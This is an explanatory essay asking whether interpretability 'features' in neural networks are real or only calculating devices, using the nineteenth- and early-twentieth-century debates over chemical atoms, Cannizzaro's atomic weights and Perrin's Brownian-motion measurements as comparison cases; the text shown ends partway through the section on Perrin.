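# Whether features in neural networks are real or calculating devices, judged by the cases of atoms and quarks

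## What it means to call a theoretical entity real or a calculating device

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many stages of simple arithmetic. A training process adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Because engineers do not write the rules the network follows, they end up with a program that works but no explanation of how. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find that explanation. They speak of "features", which are patterns in a network's internal activity that stand for something, such as a vertical edge in a picture or the Golden Gate Bridge. They infer features from measurements, and they disagree about whether features are parts of how the network works or a convenient way for people to talk about it.

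In the nineteenth century chemists disputed whether atoms existed or only made the arithmetic of reactions easier, and in the 1960s physicists had a similar dispute about quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons. Evidence settled both disputes, but whether there is comparable evidence for features depends on what "features are real" means, and it can mean several things.

### Realism, instrumentalism and constructive empiricism

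Philosophers call atoms and quarks "unobservable" because nobody can perceive them with unaided senses. Realism about such an entity is the view that the evidence justifies believing it exists, and not only that talking about it is useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* entry, realists hold that the world is as it is independently of anyone's mind, that statements about unobservable things are literally true or false, and that our best theories give us knowledge of such things. Most realists admit that any particular theory could turn out to be wrong.

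Instrumentalism is the view that a theoretical entity is a device for organising and predicting observations, with no commitment to its existence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* traces the dispute over this view to the beginnings of modern science. Cardinal Bellarmine and Galileo could have used the same calculations to find Mars in the sky, but Bellarmine treated Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy as a useful instrument that fitted the observed motions of the planets, while Galileo held that the planets really do go round the sun.

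A stricter form of instrumentalism was influential in the first half of the twentieth century. Philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap held that words for unobservable things get their meaning only from words for observable ones, so that "electron" might mean a white streak in a cloud chamber (a vessel of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails). On this account, a physicist who found a second way of detecting electrons would have changed the meaning of the word "electron". Such difficulties did much to end the movement.

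Bas van Fraassen revived anti-realism in 1980 by dropping its theory of meaning while keeping its caution about unobservable entities. On his view, constructive empiricism, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, which means roughly that their claims about observable things and events are true. Accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. Van Fraassen agrees with the realist that "there are electrons" means what it appears to mean and is either true or false, but he declines to say which. Hricko's *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science* describes him as an agnostic about unobservable entities rather than an atheist who denies them, and adds that he does not call belief in them irrational.

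According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* entry, accepting a theory also includes a practical commitment to go on explaining new phenomena within its framework. A constructive empiricist chemist can therefore talk about atoms and plan experiments around them without believing in them. Fluent talk about an entity doesn't prove that a scientist believes in it, and this applies to interpretability researchers when they talk about features.

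The weak point of constructive empiricism is its distinction between observable and unobservable things. Van Fraassen counts the moons of Jupiter as observable and electrons as unobservable, and he holds that a person looking through a microscope sees an image rather than a cell. Norton (2023), in *Constructive Empiricism*, objects that this makes what we may believe depend on an accident of human anatomy. Migratory birds can sense the earth's magnetic field. If people acquired the same sense, constructive empiricists could believe in the field, yet physicists with compass needles have already mapped it better than any bird.

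The distinction between what can and cannot be observed matters less for networks than it did for atoms. An engineer can print every number inside a network, so nothing in it is hidden as atoms once were. The dispute is over whether a pattern among those numbers should count as a real part of the network.

### Existence, truth and division

Someone who asks whether atoms are real may be asking whether they exist, whether atomic theory is true, or whether atoms are the right units to divide matter into, and these questions can have different answers.

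One can believe that a theoretical entity exists without believing everything the theory says about it. Jean Perrin, the French physicist whose experiments in the early twentieth century persuaded most of the remaining doubters about atoms, treated molecules in his calculations as perfectly hard, perfectly elastic balls, though he knew this was a simplification. Maddy (2020), in *On the question of realism*, takes Perrin to have established only that matter at small scales consists of particles in random motion. One can accept that and regard the hard, elastic balls as a convenience. Entity realists take a similar position in general. They believe in the things that experimenters can manipulate to produce further effects, but remain doubtful about the theories that describe those things.

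A theory can also have excellent support even though its subject is not literally as the theory describes it. Engineers successfully calculate the flow of water by treating it as a continuous, infinitely divisible fluid, although it consists of molecules. *Small-r realism* (Norton, 2026) gives a harder case. When a kilogram of water boils at 100 °C under normal pressure, its internal energy rises by 2,087 kilojoules and its entropy by 6.0471 kilojoules per kelvin. Measurement supports both figures about equally well. Physicists agree that the energy is something the water has gained, but they disagree about what the entropy figure describes. Some take it to be a physical quantity, some a measure of information, and some only a tool for predicting which way a process will run.

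Division is the least familiar of these issues, and it causes the most trouble for features. Even if everyone agrees that a thing exists and that the statements about it are true, it may still be possible to divide it up differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that realists can accept some of this, since people may group mind-independent properties into kinds by convention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability researchers have overlooked the point. It criticises the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", a single correct way to take a network apart. In biology, by comparison, one researcher studies organs and another studies the molecules inside cells, and neither has the only correct description. The paper argues that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal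 understanding, prediction and intervention.

The biological comparison is useful but limited. Organs consist of cells and cells of molecules, so a biologist can translate a description at one level into a description at the level below. Two rival ways of dividing a network at the same level may not be related in this way.

### Deciding case by case

Much of the philosophical literature on realism is about science as a whole. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) calls such arguments "wholesale" and contrasts them with "retail" arguments about one kind of thing, such as atoms or neutrinos. The best-known wholesale argument for realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. The best-known wholesale argument against realism is that many successful past theories proved false, so present ones probably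 will too.

Magnus and Callender find the same statistical mistake in the argument from success and the argument from past failures. A medical test might detect a disease in everyone who has it and give a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease, about 51 people in a thousand will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. A positive result therefore means about a 2 per cent chance of illness, even though the test is a good one. A theory's success is like a positive result. How likely a successful theory is to be true depends on how common true theories were among the candidates, and nobody has a way of counting those. The argument from past failures has the same problem, because a high rate of falsehood among old successes may only reflect how rare true theories used to be.

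Retail arguments rely on the evidence for a particular entity rather than on the overall record of science. When Maddy's ideal inquirer is asked why she believes in atoms, she cites Brownian motion (the jitter of tiny grains suspended in a liquid), cloud chambers and electron microscopes. Asay, in *Going Local*, defends the same approach one discipline at a time, so a philosopher might end up a realist about biology and a constructive empiricist about physics. Asay's claim is about method. Realism could still turn out to be right for every science, but it would have to be defended separately for each one.

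A general worry about scientific theories can still apply when we judge entities one at a time. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists often accept a theory because it is the best explanation anyone has thought of, and that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of the explanation that was later accepted. Maddy imagines Perrin replying that atomic theory had been making good predictions for about a century, and that he was using Brownian motion to put it to the hardest available test, not inventing it to explain Brownian motion. That seems a fair answer for atoms, but it depends on the details of the evidence for them and doesn't support the reality of any other entity. The existence of atoms and quarks is therefore no reason to expect that features are real too. The older cases can still show which kinds of evidence deserved to persuade people, and why.

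### Activations, directions and features

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron computes one number from the numbers in the layer before it, mainly by multiplying each by an adjustable weight and adding the results. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for a given input. Layers in large language models compute thousands of numbers, but a layer of two neurons is enough to show the problem. If the first neuron computes 4 and the second computes 2, the activation is (4, 2), which one can draw as an arrow reaching four steps to the right and two up.

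A direction is the way such an arrow points. The direction (1, 0) involves only the first neuron, (0, 1) involves only the second, and the diagonal direction (1, 1) involves both equally. A feature, as most researchers now use the term, is a direction or other pattern in the activations that is thought to represent something.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers use "feature" for single neurons, directions, the entries of learned dictionaries and the components of circuits, the sub-networks behind particular behaviours. People also use the word for the thing represented. Williams and colleagues separate the two senses with terms from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal pattern, and the content is what the pattern stands for. The argument over realism is about vehicles. If a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge,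 the question is whether the internal pattern is real, not whether the bridge exists.

Researchers commonly assume that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) writes the assumption as

h = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + b

where h is the activation, each f is the direction of one feature, each α is a number giving roughly the degree to which that feature is present in the input, and b is a constant offset. With the offset at zero, the example activation comes out as

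(4, 2) = 4 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1)

which is just the two neurons listed separately. It also comes out as

(4, 2) = 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

and this is equally exact. Compare two thermometers, one reading 4 degrees and the other 2. One person reports the two readings. Another reports that the average is 3 and that each thermometer is 1 degree away from it. Both reports are correct, and either can be worked out from the other. Nor is there anything special about these two pairs of directions, since any two that do not lie along the same line would serve, with suitable multipliers.

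This differs from the usual philosophical problem of underdetermination, in which two contradictory theories fit the same data, because both sums are true statements about the activation. A researcher who says that (1, 1) is one of the network's own features therefore needs a reason other than the truth of either sum.

One possible reason comes from looking at many inputs. If the activations for other inputs were (3, 3), (5, 5) and (2, −2), the diagonal directions would describe each of them with a single nonzero multiplier, while the neuron directions would need two. Researchers call a description sparse when few of its multipliers are nonzero, and many of them take sparseness as a sign that they have found the right directions. Whether sparseness is such a sign is a substantive question about networks that we can't settle with algebra.

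### Superposition, dictionaries, probes and interventions

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. For example, two neurons could carry three features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The overlap causes interference. When only the (1, 1) feature is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 2), so measuring along (1, 0) gives 2 even though the (1, 0) feature is absent. A network can tolerate such false readings as long as few features are active at once. Superposition would help explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, but it is not the only possible cause. Features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) would not interfere, because these directions are at right angles, but each neuron would still take part in both.

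A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. Each dictionary entry is a candidate feature, called a latent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that researchers often prefer "latent" because "feature" already has too many meanings. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to activations from language models. The method runs at large scale, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers have not resolved whether the directions it returns are the model's own.

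A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. A probe on the two-neuron layer might add the two values and output "yes" whenever the total is above 5. For (4, 2), the total is 6, so the probe outputs "yes".

An intervention is a change made to the activations to see how it affects the output. Researchers may delete a component (ablation), replace part of an activation with its value from a different input (patching), or push the activation along a chosen direction (steering). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a pattern of reasoning in which researchers propose internal variables, derive predictions from them, and then intervene to test the predictions.

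In the example, suppose the next layer subtracts the second neuron's value from the first, so that (4, 2) gives an output of 2. Deleting the (1, 1) component leaves (1, −1), and the output is still 2. Deleting the (1, −1) component instead leaves (3, 3), and the output falls to 0. The output therefore depends on the (1, −1) direction and not on the (1, 1) direction, even though the probe could read the total. This is a reason to prefer the diagonal description for this network, but it does not make the neuron-by-neuron description false, because someone using that description would also have predicted all of these outputs correctly.

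## Chemical atoms from Dalton to Ostwald

In 1808 the English chemist John Dalton proposed that every chemical element consists of atoms, that all atoms of one element have the same weight, and that atoms of different elements join in fixed numbers to form compounds. Chemists soon began to write formulas such as H₂O, which a student today reads as two atoms of hydrogen joined to one of oxygen. Many nineteenth-century chemists used these formulas without believing in atoms. At the end of the century, a few eminent scientists still doubted that atoms existed.

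Dalton argued for atoms mainly from the weights in which elements combine. Water always contains about eight grams of oxygen for each gram of hydrogen, however it is made. Carbon forms two oxides, and 12 grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen in one and 32 grams, twice as much, in the other. We would expect such simple ratios if elements combine in whole atoms. But Chalmers points out in *Transforming Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science* that chemists had no evidence for Dalton's atoms apart from the proportions the atoms were supposed to explain. Even the only available explanation can be wrong, as it was when physicists in the mid-nineteenth century could explain light only as a wave in an elastic aether, which does not exist.

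### Three quantities and one measurement

Dalton's theory connects the proportions in which elements combine, the formulas of their compounds and the relative weights of their atoms. Anyone who knows two of these can work out the third. The trouble, according to van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, was that chemists could measure only the proportions. For water the connection is

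weight of oxygen ÷ weight of hydrogen = (oxygen atoms ÷ hydrogen atoms) × (weight of an oxygen atom ÷ weight of a hydrogen atom)

and weighing shows that the left-hand side is about 8. If water is HO, there is one oxygen atom for each hydrogen atom, so an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If water is H₂O, there is only half an oxygen atom for each hydrogen atom, so an oxygen atom must weigh 16 times as much. More accurate scales would give a better figure than 8, but they would not help anyone choose between the formulas.

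Dalton chose formulas by a rule of simplicity. When chemists knew only one compound of two elements, he gave it one atom of each, which made water HO. He thought that atoms of the same kind repel each other, so the most stable compound has the fewest of them. The rule was wrong about water and gave no clear answer for the two oxides of carbon, since either could be the simple one. William Wollaston complained in 1814 that in such cases the decision was "purely theoretical".

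The Swedish chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius, who introduced modern formulas in 1813, pointed out that they work equally well without atoms. If H stands for any chosen portion of hydrogen and O for a corresponding portion of oxygen, H₂O means two portions of hydrogen for every one of oxygen. Other chemists wrote of equivalents, parcels or doses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* agrees with Berzelius that chemists of the time could test nothing in Dalton's theory beyond the laws of proportion and the law of combining gas volumes. Berzelius did not reject atoms himself, and he later speculated that electrical forces held them together.

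If the symbols stand only for portions, then HO with oxygen at 8 and H₂O with oxygen at 16 record the same weighings, just as one can write the activation (4, 2) in terms of single neurons or of diagonal directions. Chemists could then have chosen either formula by agreement. But if the symbols stand for atoms, the two formulas contradict each other, because a water molecule cannot contain both one hydrogen atom and two. Chemists who believed in atoms therefore needed evidence to choose between the formulas.

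Van Fraassen calls what they needed empirical grounding, an idea he takes from the mathematician Hermann Weyl. It has two parts. Determinability requires that measurement can, in some conditions, fix the value of each significant quantity in a theory. Concordance requires that different ways of measuring the quantity give the same value.

Scientists usually have to rely on the theory itself to turn a reading into a value. A physicist can compare two masses by hanging them over a pulley and timing their motion, but the calculation assumes Newton's laws. To avoid circularity, van Fraassen adopts the philosopher Clark Glymour's condition that the same measurements could have had results that contradicted the theory. He illustrates it with the gas law PV = RT, in which R is a constant that nobody measures directly. A pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 30 give R = 0.2. A second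 measurement of 3, 1 and 15 gives 0.2 again. If the second temperature had been 11, R would have been about 0.27, and no single value would have fitted both measurements.

### How chemists settled the formulas

Gases provided a way to choose between HO and H₂O. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that gases combine in simple ratios by volume, so that two litres of hydrogen and one litre of oxygen make two litres of steam at the same temperature and pressure. In 1811 Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of all gases, under the same conditions, contain equal numbers of molecules. Each molecule of oxygen must then split in half to form two molecules of steam. Dalton saw this and rejected the hypothesis, because he held that atoms do not split. The solution was to distinguish atoms from molecules. If a molecule of oxygen consists of two atoms, it can divide while the atoms stay whole, and if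 a molecule of hydrogen also has two atoms, steam must be H₂O.

Chemists could also use Avogadro's hypothesis to compare the weights of molecules. A litre of steam weighs nine times as much as a litre of hydrogen under the same conditions. If both contain the same number of molecules, a water molecule weighs nine times as much as a hydrogen molecule.

In 1819 Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit offered a different method for finding atomic weights. They proposed that an atom of any element needs the same amount of heat to warm it by one degree. A gram of an element with heavier atoms contains fewer of them, so it should need less heat. Multiplying an element's specific heat (the heat that warms one gram by one degree) by its atomic weight should therefore give about the same number for every element. Chemists could not rely on this rule much at first, because they needed some atomic weights to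 check it and knew of exceptions.

Stanislao Cannizzaro put these methods together in *Given in the Royal University of Genoa*, an 1858 letter about his lecture course. He set the weight of a hydrogen molecule at 2, which made a water molecule weigh 18, and used chemical analysis to divide the 18 into 16 parts of oxygen and 2 of hydrogen. He did the same for more than thirty substances. A molecule of ether also contained 16 parts of oxygen, acetic acid contained 32, and anhydrous acetic acid 48. If an oxygen atom weighed 8, it would be a strange coincidence that none of these molecules contained 8, 24 or 40 parts of oxygen. Cannizzaro concluded that the smallest quantity of an element, of which all the others are whole multiples, should be called an atom.

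He used specific heats to check atomic weights. Many chemists gave mercury an atomic weight of 100, but the densities of its vapours indicated 200. Multiplying the specific heat of solid mercury, 0.03241, by 200 gives 6.48, close to the same product for bromine (6.75) and iodine (6.87), while multiplying it by 100 gives only 3.24.

Organic chemists had meanwhile been working out formulas from reactions. The simplest formula that fits the proportions in acetic acid is CH₂O. Chlorine can replace hydrogen in the acid in three stages, producing three further acids with chlorine in the ratio 1:2:3, and a metal can replace a fourth portion of hydrogen when the acid forms a salt. This requires at least four hydrogens, so chemists doubled the formula to C₂H₄O₂. By about 1860 such arguments had produced an almost unique set of formulas, and the underlying atomic weights matched Cannizzaro's. Chalmers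 considers this match the main vindication of Cannizzaro's method.

The two sets of results match impressively, but they were not fully independent. Cannizzaro recalled that the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas had got organic chemists into the habit of choosing formulas that represented equal volumes of vapour, which amounts to using Avogadro's hypothesis. The reactions and specific heats were better checks because they could have contradicted the vapour densities.

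Cannizzaro made these remarks in September 1860 at a congress in Karlsruhe. Kekulé and two colleagues had organised it because chemists were using the same symbols for different weights. According to Wurtz's *Account of the Sessions of the International Congress of Chemists in Karlsruhe* (1929), about 140 chemists came. Cannizzaro urged them to adopt a consistent system based on Avogadro's hypothesis, while admitting that carbon did not obey the specific-heat rule. The congress did not vote for his system and expressed only a wish that chemists put a bar through the symbols of elements whose weights had doubled. At the end a colleague handed out copies of Cannizzaro's letter, and chemists accepted his system over the following years.

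Cannizzaro's table gave chemists relative atomic weights, but not the actual weight of any atom. He used to ask his students to suppose that half a molecule of hydrogen weighed a millionth of a milligram, which would turn every number in the table into a real weight. Then he told them nobody could know the true figure. He also noted in his letter that anyone who found molecules too hypothetical could restate his law using the weights of elements in equal volumes of gas.

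### Measurements that did not fit

Dumas had tried to give atomic weights a firmer basis in the 1820s and 1830s by measuring the densities of vapours, but his results seemed to make no sense. If every element has two atoms to a molecule, as hydrogen does, then on Cannizzaro's later scale the density of mercury vapour gives mercury an atomic weight of 100, while its specific heat gives 200. On the same assumption, the density of sulphur vapour gives sulphur an atomic weight of 96, three times the accepted 32.

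In an 1836 lecture Dumas said, "If I had my way, I should erase the word 'atom' from science", and added that chemistry must never go beyond experiment. He was complaining that different measurements of atomic weight disagreed, which is a failure of concordance. Philosophers often quote this as a rejection of everything unobservable, but van Fraassen restores the preceding sentence, in which Dumas says he is convinced that the so-called atoms of the chemists are really groups of molecules. Dumas therefore had an opinion about what invisible particles are made of, and was not trying to ban them from chemistry.

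The mistake was to assume that all elements have the same number of atoms in their molecules. Marc Gaudin, a student of Dumas, had already dropped this assumption. If a molecule of mercury vapour is a single atom and a molecule of sulphur vapour has six, the densities give the correct atomic weights, 200 and 32. Taken alone, this repair is suspiciously easy, since one can fit almost any density by choosing a convenient number of atoms. But specific heats supported the same atomic weights, which made the repair convincing.

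The kinetic theory of gases, which explains heat and pressure by the motion of molecules, had a more stubborn problem. A gas needs more heat to warm it by one degree if it is free to expand, because it does work in pushing outwards. The ratio between the heat it needs at constant pressure and the heat it needs at constant volume depends on n, the number of independent ways in which a molecule can hold energy:

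ratio = (n + 2) ÷ n

A smooth, hard ball can move in three directions, so n is 3 and the ratio should be 5/3, or 1.67. Experiments gave 1.4.

A ratio of 1.4 corresponds to n = 5, the value for a rigid dumbbell that can move in three directions and rotate about two axes. But gases emit and absorb light of particular colours, and James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's main architects, saw that their molecules would have to vibrate to do so. Vibration raises n and lowers the predicted ratio below 1.4. Maxwell wrote in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis", and in 1875 he told the Chemical Society that it was the greatest difficulty the molecular theory had yet met.

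Physicists solved the problem only with quantum theory, according to which the vibrations of such molecules take up hardly any energy at ordinary temperatures. The molecules were real and the mechanics that Maxwell applied to them was wrong, but in 1875 nobody could tell whether the mistake was in the mechanics or in the belief that molecules existed.

### Chemical atoms, physical atoms and energetics

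Chemists could avoid much of this trouble by separating two ideas of the atom, as August Kekulé did explicitly in 1867. A chemical atom is the smallest part of an element that takes part in reactions, and chemists learn its properties from them, including its valency, the number of bonds it can form. A physical atom is a particle whose size, shape and forces are specified by a theory in physics. Kekulé committed himself only to chemical atoms, which chemists could keep even if physicists abandoned the kinetic theory.

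Others would not commit even to that. Edward Frankland, whose work helped to establish valency, called talk of atoms "a kind of ladder to assist the chemist". Chalmers defends this attitude as reasonable until some time after 1860, because compounds might have been divisible without limit while keeping the structure shown in their formulas. The historian Alan Rocke disagrees. He holds that practically every chemist accepted chemical atoms, often without realising it, because using the formulas meant assuming a chemically indivisible unit of each element.

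Wilhelm Ostwald, a founder of physical chemistry, wanted to replace atoms with energy. In his programme, energetics, he treated energy as real in its own right and divided each kind of it into a capacity and an intensity, such as electric charge and voltage. He had some reason for confidence, because thermodynamics was succeeding in areas where atomism had made little progress. Dalton's followers had never explained why one substance displaces another in a reaction, but chemists could now predict the direction of a reaction from measurements of heat and entropy. In the 1870s Josiah Willard Gibbs treated certain puzzling vapours as mixtures in equilibrium and correctly predicted how their densities change with temperature. The kinetic theory produced few new results in the last years of the century. It also implied that the second law of thermodynamics, according to which heat never flows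 from cold to hot by itself, holds only with overwhelming probability, although nobody had observed an exception.

Energetics had difficulties too. Its supporters had to invent new kinds of energy for particular cases, and energy is no more visible than atoms are.

The Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach made a more general objection. He thought science should describe what we observe as economically as possible. He regarded atoms as mental aids, like mathematical functions, and thought their usefulness for summarising facts was no reason to believe they existed. It's hard to see what measurement could have refuted this view, because he could have treated any new result as another fact to summarise.

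### What the doubters doubted

The historian Stephen Brush argues that critics of the kinetic theory in this period were reacting mainly against mechanical and materialist science on philosophical grounds, and much less to technical problems such as specific heats. Mach fits that description well. Van Fraassen argues instead that scientists doubted atoms because they could not measure the theory's key quantities, or got inconsistent values when they tried. *Has Daltonian Atomism Provided Chemistry with Any Explanations?* (Needham 2004) also questions the habit of dismissing the critics as positivists with no interest in explanation.

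Van Fraassen has a stake in the matter, because if the dispute was never about unobservable things, its outcome was not a defeat for anti-realists like him. But some of his evidence is strong whatever one thinks of his philosophy. Max Planck, an avowed realist, was among the harshest critics of the kinetic theory in the 1890s. Maxwell believed in molecules and still thought the specific heats might refute the theory. A dislike of unobservable things cannot explain either man's worries.

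In 1902 the French mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré called the existence of atoms an "indifferent hypothesis", one that may help a scientist to think but makes no difference to the results. One of his examples was osmotic pressure, the pressure that builds up when water passes through a membrane into a sugar solution. The kinetic theory had led scientists to discover that dissolved sugar exerts the same pressure it would as a gas filling the same space. They could then confirm this relation by experiment without mentioning molecules. Poincaré later accepted atoms, and Demopoulos argues in *On Theories* (2017) that he did so without changing his philosophy, because scientists had by then found that independent ways of counting molecules agreed. Ostwald accepted atoms at about the same time and for similar reasons.

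So Brush seems to be right about Mach, and van Fraassen about most of the others discussed here. But that doesn't mean the others were right to hold out as long as they did.

### Counting isomers

By 1900 chemists had a strong argument for atoms that was independent of the kinetic theory. It came from isomers, which are different substances with the same numbers of the same atoms. If carbon forms four bonds and hydrogen one, the atoms of C₄H₁₀ can be joined in exactly two ways, with all four carbons in a row or with three in a row and the fourth attached to the middle one. Chemists found exactly two such substances. For C₅H₁₂ the same rules allow three arrangements, and there are three substances.

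Benzene, C₆H₆, was a harder test. Kekulé proposed in 1865 that its six carbons form a ring. If so, replacing two of the hydrogens with bromine should give three isomers, with the bromines on neighbouring carbons, separated by one carbon, or opposite each other. Adding a third bromine should give two products from the first isomer, three from the second and one from the third. In 1874 Wilhelm Körner used such counts to work out which isomer was which.

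In the same year Jacobus van 't Hoff and Joseph Le Bel independently proposed that carbon's four bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron. If the bonds lay flat in a square, CH₂Cl₂ would have two forms, with the chlorines side by side or across from each other. Only one form exists, as the tetrahedron requires. A molecule with four different groups attached to a carbon atom should also have two mirror-image forms. Chemists knew pairs of substances that differed in this way and turned polarised light in opposite directions.

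The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives little weight to the argument from isomers because atomists fitted isomerism into their theory after chemists had discovered it. This objection is fair for the discovery that isomers exist, but less fair for later predictions of the number of isomers, which followed from rules about bonds and could have turned out wrong.

Ostwald and the physicist Pierre Duhem had a better reply. They accepted that the formulas showed some real structure, but denied that it had to be an arrangement of atoms. A magnetic field has the symmetry of a spinning disc although nothing in it spins, and perhaps a compound could have the symmetry of a tetrahedron without containing atoms arranged in one. Nobody could refute this in 1900. But judged on the arrangement of atoms alone, the believers in atoms had the better case, because Ostwald and Duhem could not themselves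 predict how many isomers a compound should have. They had to take the numbers from diagrams that other chemists had drawn with atoms in mind.

Chemists could use isomer counts to work out how atoms were arranged, but not how big they were, which Cannizzaro had told his students nobody could know. C₄H₁₀ has two isomers whether a gram of it contains a million molecules or a million million million.

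## Perrin's count of molecules

Tiny grains suspended in water are large enough to see under a microscope but light enough for molecules to push about. In 1905 Albert Einstein showed how to calculate N, the number of molecules in a mole, from the distances such grains wander. Jean Perrin and his students in Paris began measuring these distances in 1908. Their values for N roughly matched those that other physicists had obtained from quite different phenomena, such as radioactivity and the blue of the sky. This agreement persuaded most of the scientists who still doubted that molecules existed.

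### A movement with no outside cause

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown watched grains from pollen jittering in water. He suspected at first that they were alive, but specks of mineral jittered too. Over the next sixty years people blamed vibration, currents, electricity, surface tension and the heat of the microscope lamp. According to *Colloidal suspensions, Brownian motion, molecular reality* (Haw, 2002), the French physicist Léon Gouy's experiments in the late 1880s did most to rule out these outside causes.

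Perrin (1916), in *Atoms*, collected the evidence. The grains moved as briskly on a firm support in the country at night as on a town table shaken by heavy traffic. Dimming the light made no difference. Two grains less than a grain's width apart moved independently, so a current could not have been carrying both. The movement never stopped, even in drops of liquid trapped inside quartz for thousands of years. Smaller grains moved more, but their composition hardly mattered.

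This left the liquid as the cause. If a liquid consists of moving molecules, they strike a suspended grain from all sides, and on a small grain the blows do not quite cancel. One objection was that a molecule is far too light to move a grain visibly. The physicist Marian von Smoluchowski replied that a visible movement is the sum of a great many small pushes.

Gouy argued in 1895 that Brownian motion showed molecular agitation. In the same journal volume, Ostwald attacked the atomists for relying on a hypothesis that nobody could ever verify. Ostwald may not have known of Gouy's argument, which in any case was not quantitative.

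### Einstein's formula

Experimenters had tried to measure how fast the grains moved, but the shorter the interval between two sightings, the higher the speed came out. A grain changes direction so often that the straight line between two sightings is always shorter than the path it took, and more frequent sightings capture more of the turns. Einstein avoided the problem by asking only how far a grain ends up from where it started.

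Suppose a grain takes steps of one unit, each equally likely to be left or right. After two steps, the four equally likely positions are +2, 0, 0 and −2. The average position is 0, but the average of the squares is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2. After three steps the average square is 3, and it rises by 1 with each further step. The mean square displacement therefore grows in proportion to time, and the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of time, so a grain typically gets twice as far in four minutes as in one.

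To find the rate of this growth, Einstein considered grains that have settled into a steady distribution under a downward pull. The pull drags them down at a speed limited by the friction of the liquid, and their random motion spreads them back up from the crowded region below. In a steady state the two flows are equal. Einstein assumed that the grains exert pressure as the molecules of a gas would, and he took the friction from Stokes' law, a formula for the drag on a small sphere. The result is

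mean square displacement = RTt ÷ (3πNaη)

where the displacement is along one horizontal axis, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature, t is the time, a is the radius of the grain and η is the viscosity of the liquid. Everything except N is measurable with a thermometer, a clock, a microscope and a viscometer.

For a grain of radius 0.5 micrometres watched for one minute in water at 20 °C, the temperature is 293 kelvin and the viscosity is about 0.001 pascal-seconds. The top line is 8.314 × 293 × 60, or about 146,000. With the modern value of N, the bottom line is 3π × (6.02 × 10²³) × (5 × 10⁻⁷) × 0.001, or about 2.84 × 10¹⁵. Dividing gives 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres, and the square root of this is about 7 micrometres, which is large enough to measure under a good microscope.

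One can also calculate N from the distance the grain wanders. If molecules were so small that N was a hundred times larger, the grain would wander only 0.7 micrometres in a minute. If matter were continuous, N would be infinite and the formula would give no movement.

The first tests went badly for Einstein's theory. In 1908 Victor Henri filmed grains of latex through a microscope and found that the distances they moved grew with time roughly as Einstein had predicted, but were the wrong size. According to Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, Perrin himself at first suspected that Einstein had made an unjustified assumption. Some French physicists thought that electrical forces from ions in the liquid might also be moving the grains.

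### Weighing molecules with grains of resin

Einstein's formula requires the radius of the grains, and natural suspensions contain grains of many sizes. Perrin used gamboge, a yellow resin pigment that forms tiny spheres in water. He spun the suspension in a centrifuge, where the larger grains settle first, and repeated this until he had separated out grains of nearly equal size. After several months, he had obtained a few tenths of a gram of usable grains from a kilogram of gamboge.

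He then measured the grains' radius in three ways. He let a drop dry so that the grains lined up, and measured the length of a row. He made the water slightly acidic so that the grains stuck to the glass, counted them, and divided their total mass by their number. He also timed how fast a cloud of grains sank and worked out the radius from Stokes' law. For the best batches the results differed by less than 1 per cent.

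His first method for finding N did not use Einstein's formula. Air is thinner on a mountain than at sea level because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion scatters them. Perrin supposed that grains in water behave like the molecules of a very heavy gas, so that they too should thin out by the same proportion with each equal step upwards. The law is

ln(n₁ ÷ n₂) = N × w × h ÷ (RT)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of grains in equal volumes at two levels, h is the height between the levels, w is the weight of one grain in water after allowing for buoyancy, and ln is the natural logarithm.

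The density of air halves with every 6 kilometres of height. Suppose the concentration of gamboge grains in water halves with every 6 micrometres, a billionth of that distance. If both obey the same law, a grain in water must weigh a billion times as much as an average molecule of air. Such a grain weighs about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams in water, so the molecule weighs about 4 × 10⁻²³ grams. A mole of air weighs 29 grams, so it must contain about 7 × 10²³ molecules.

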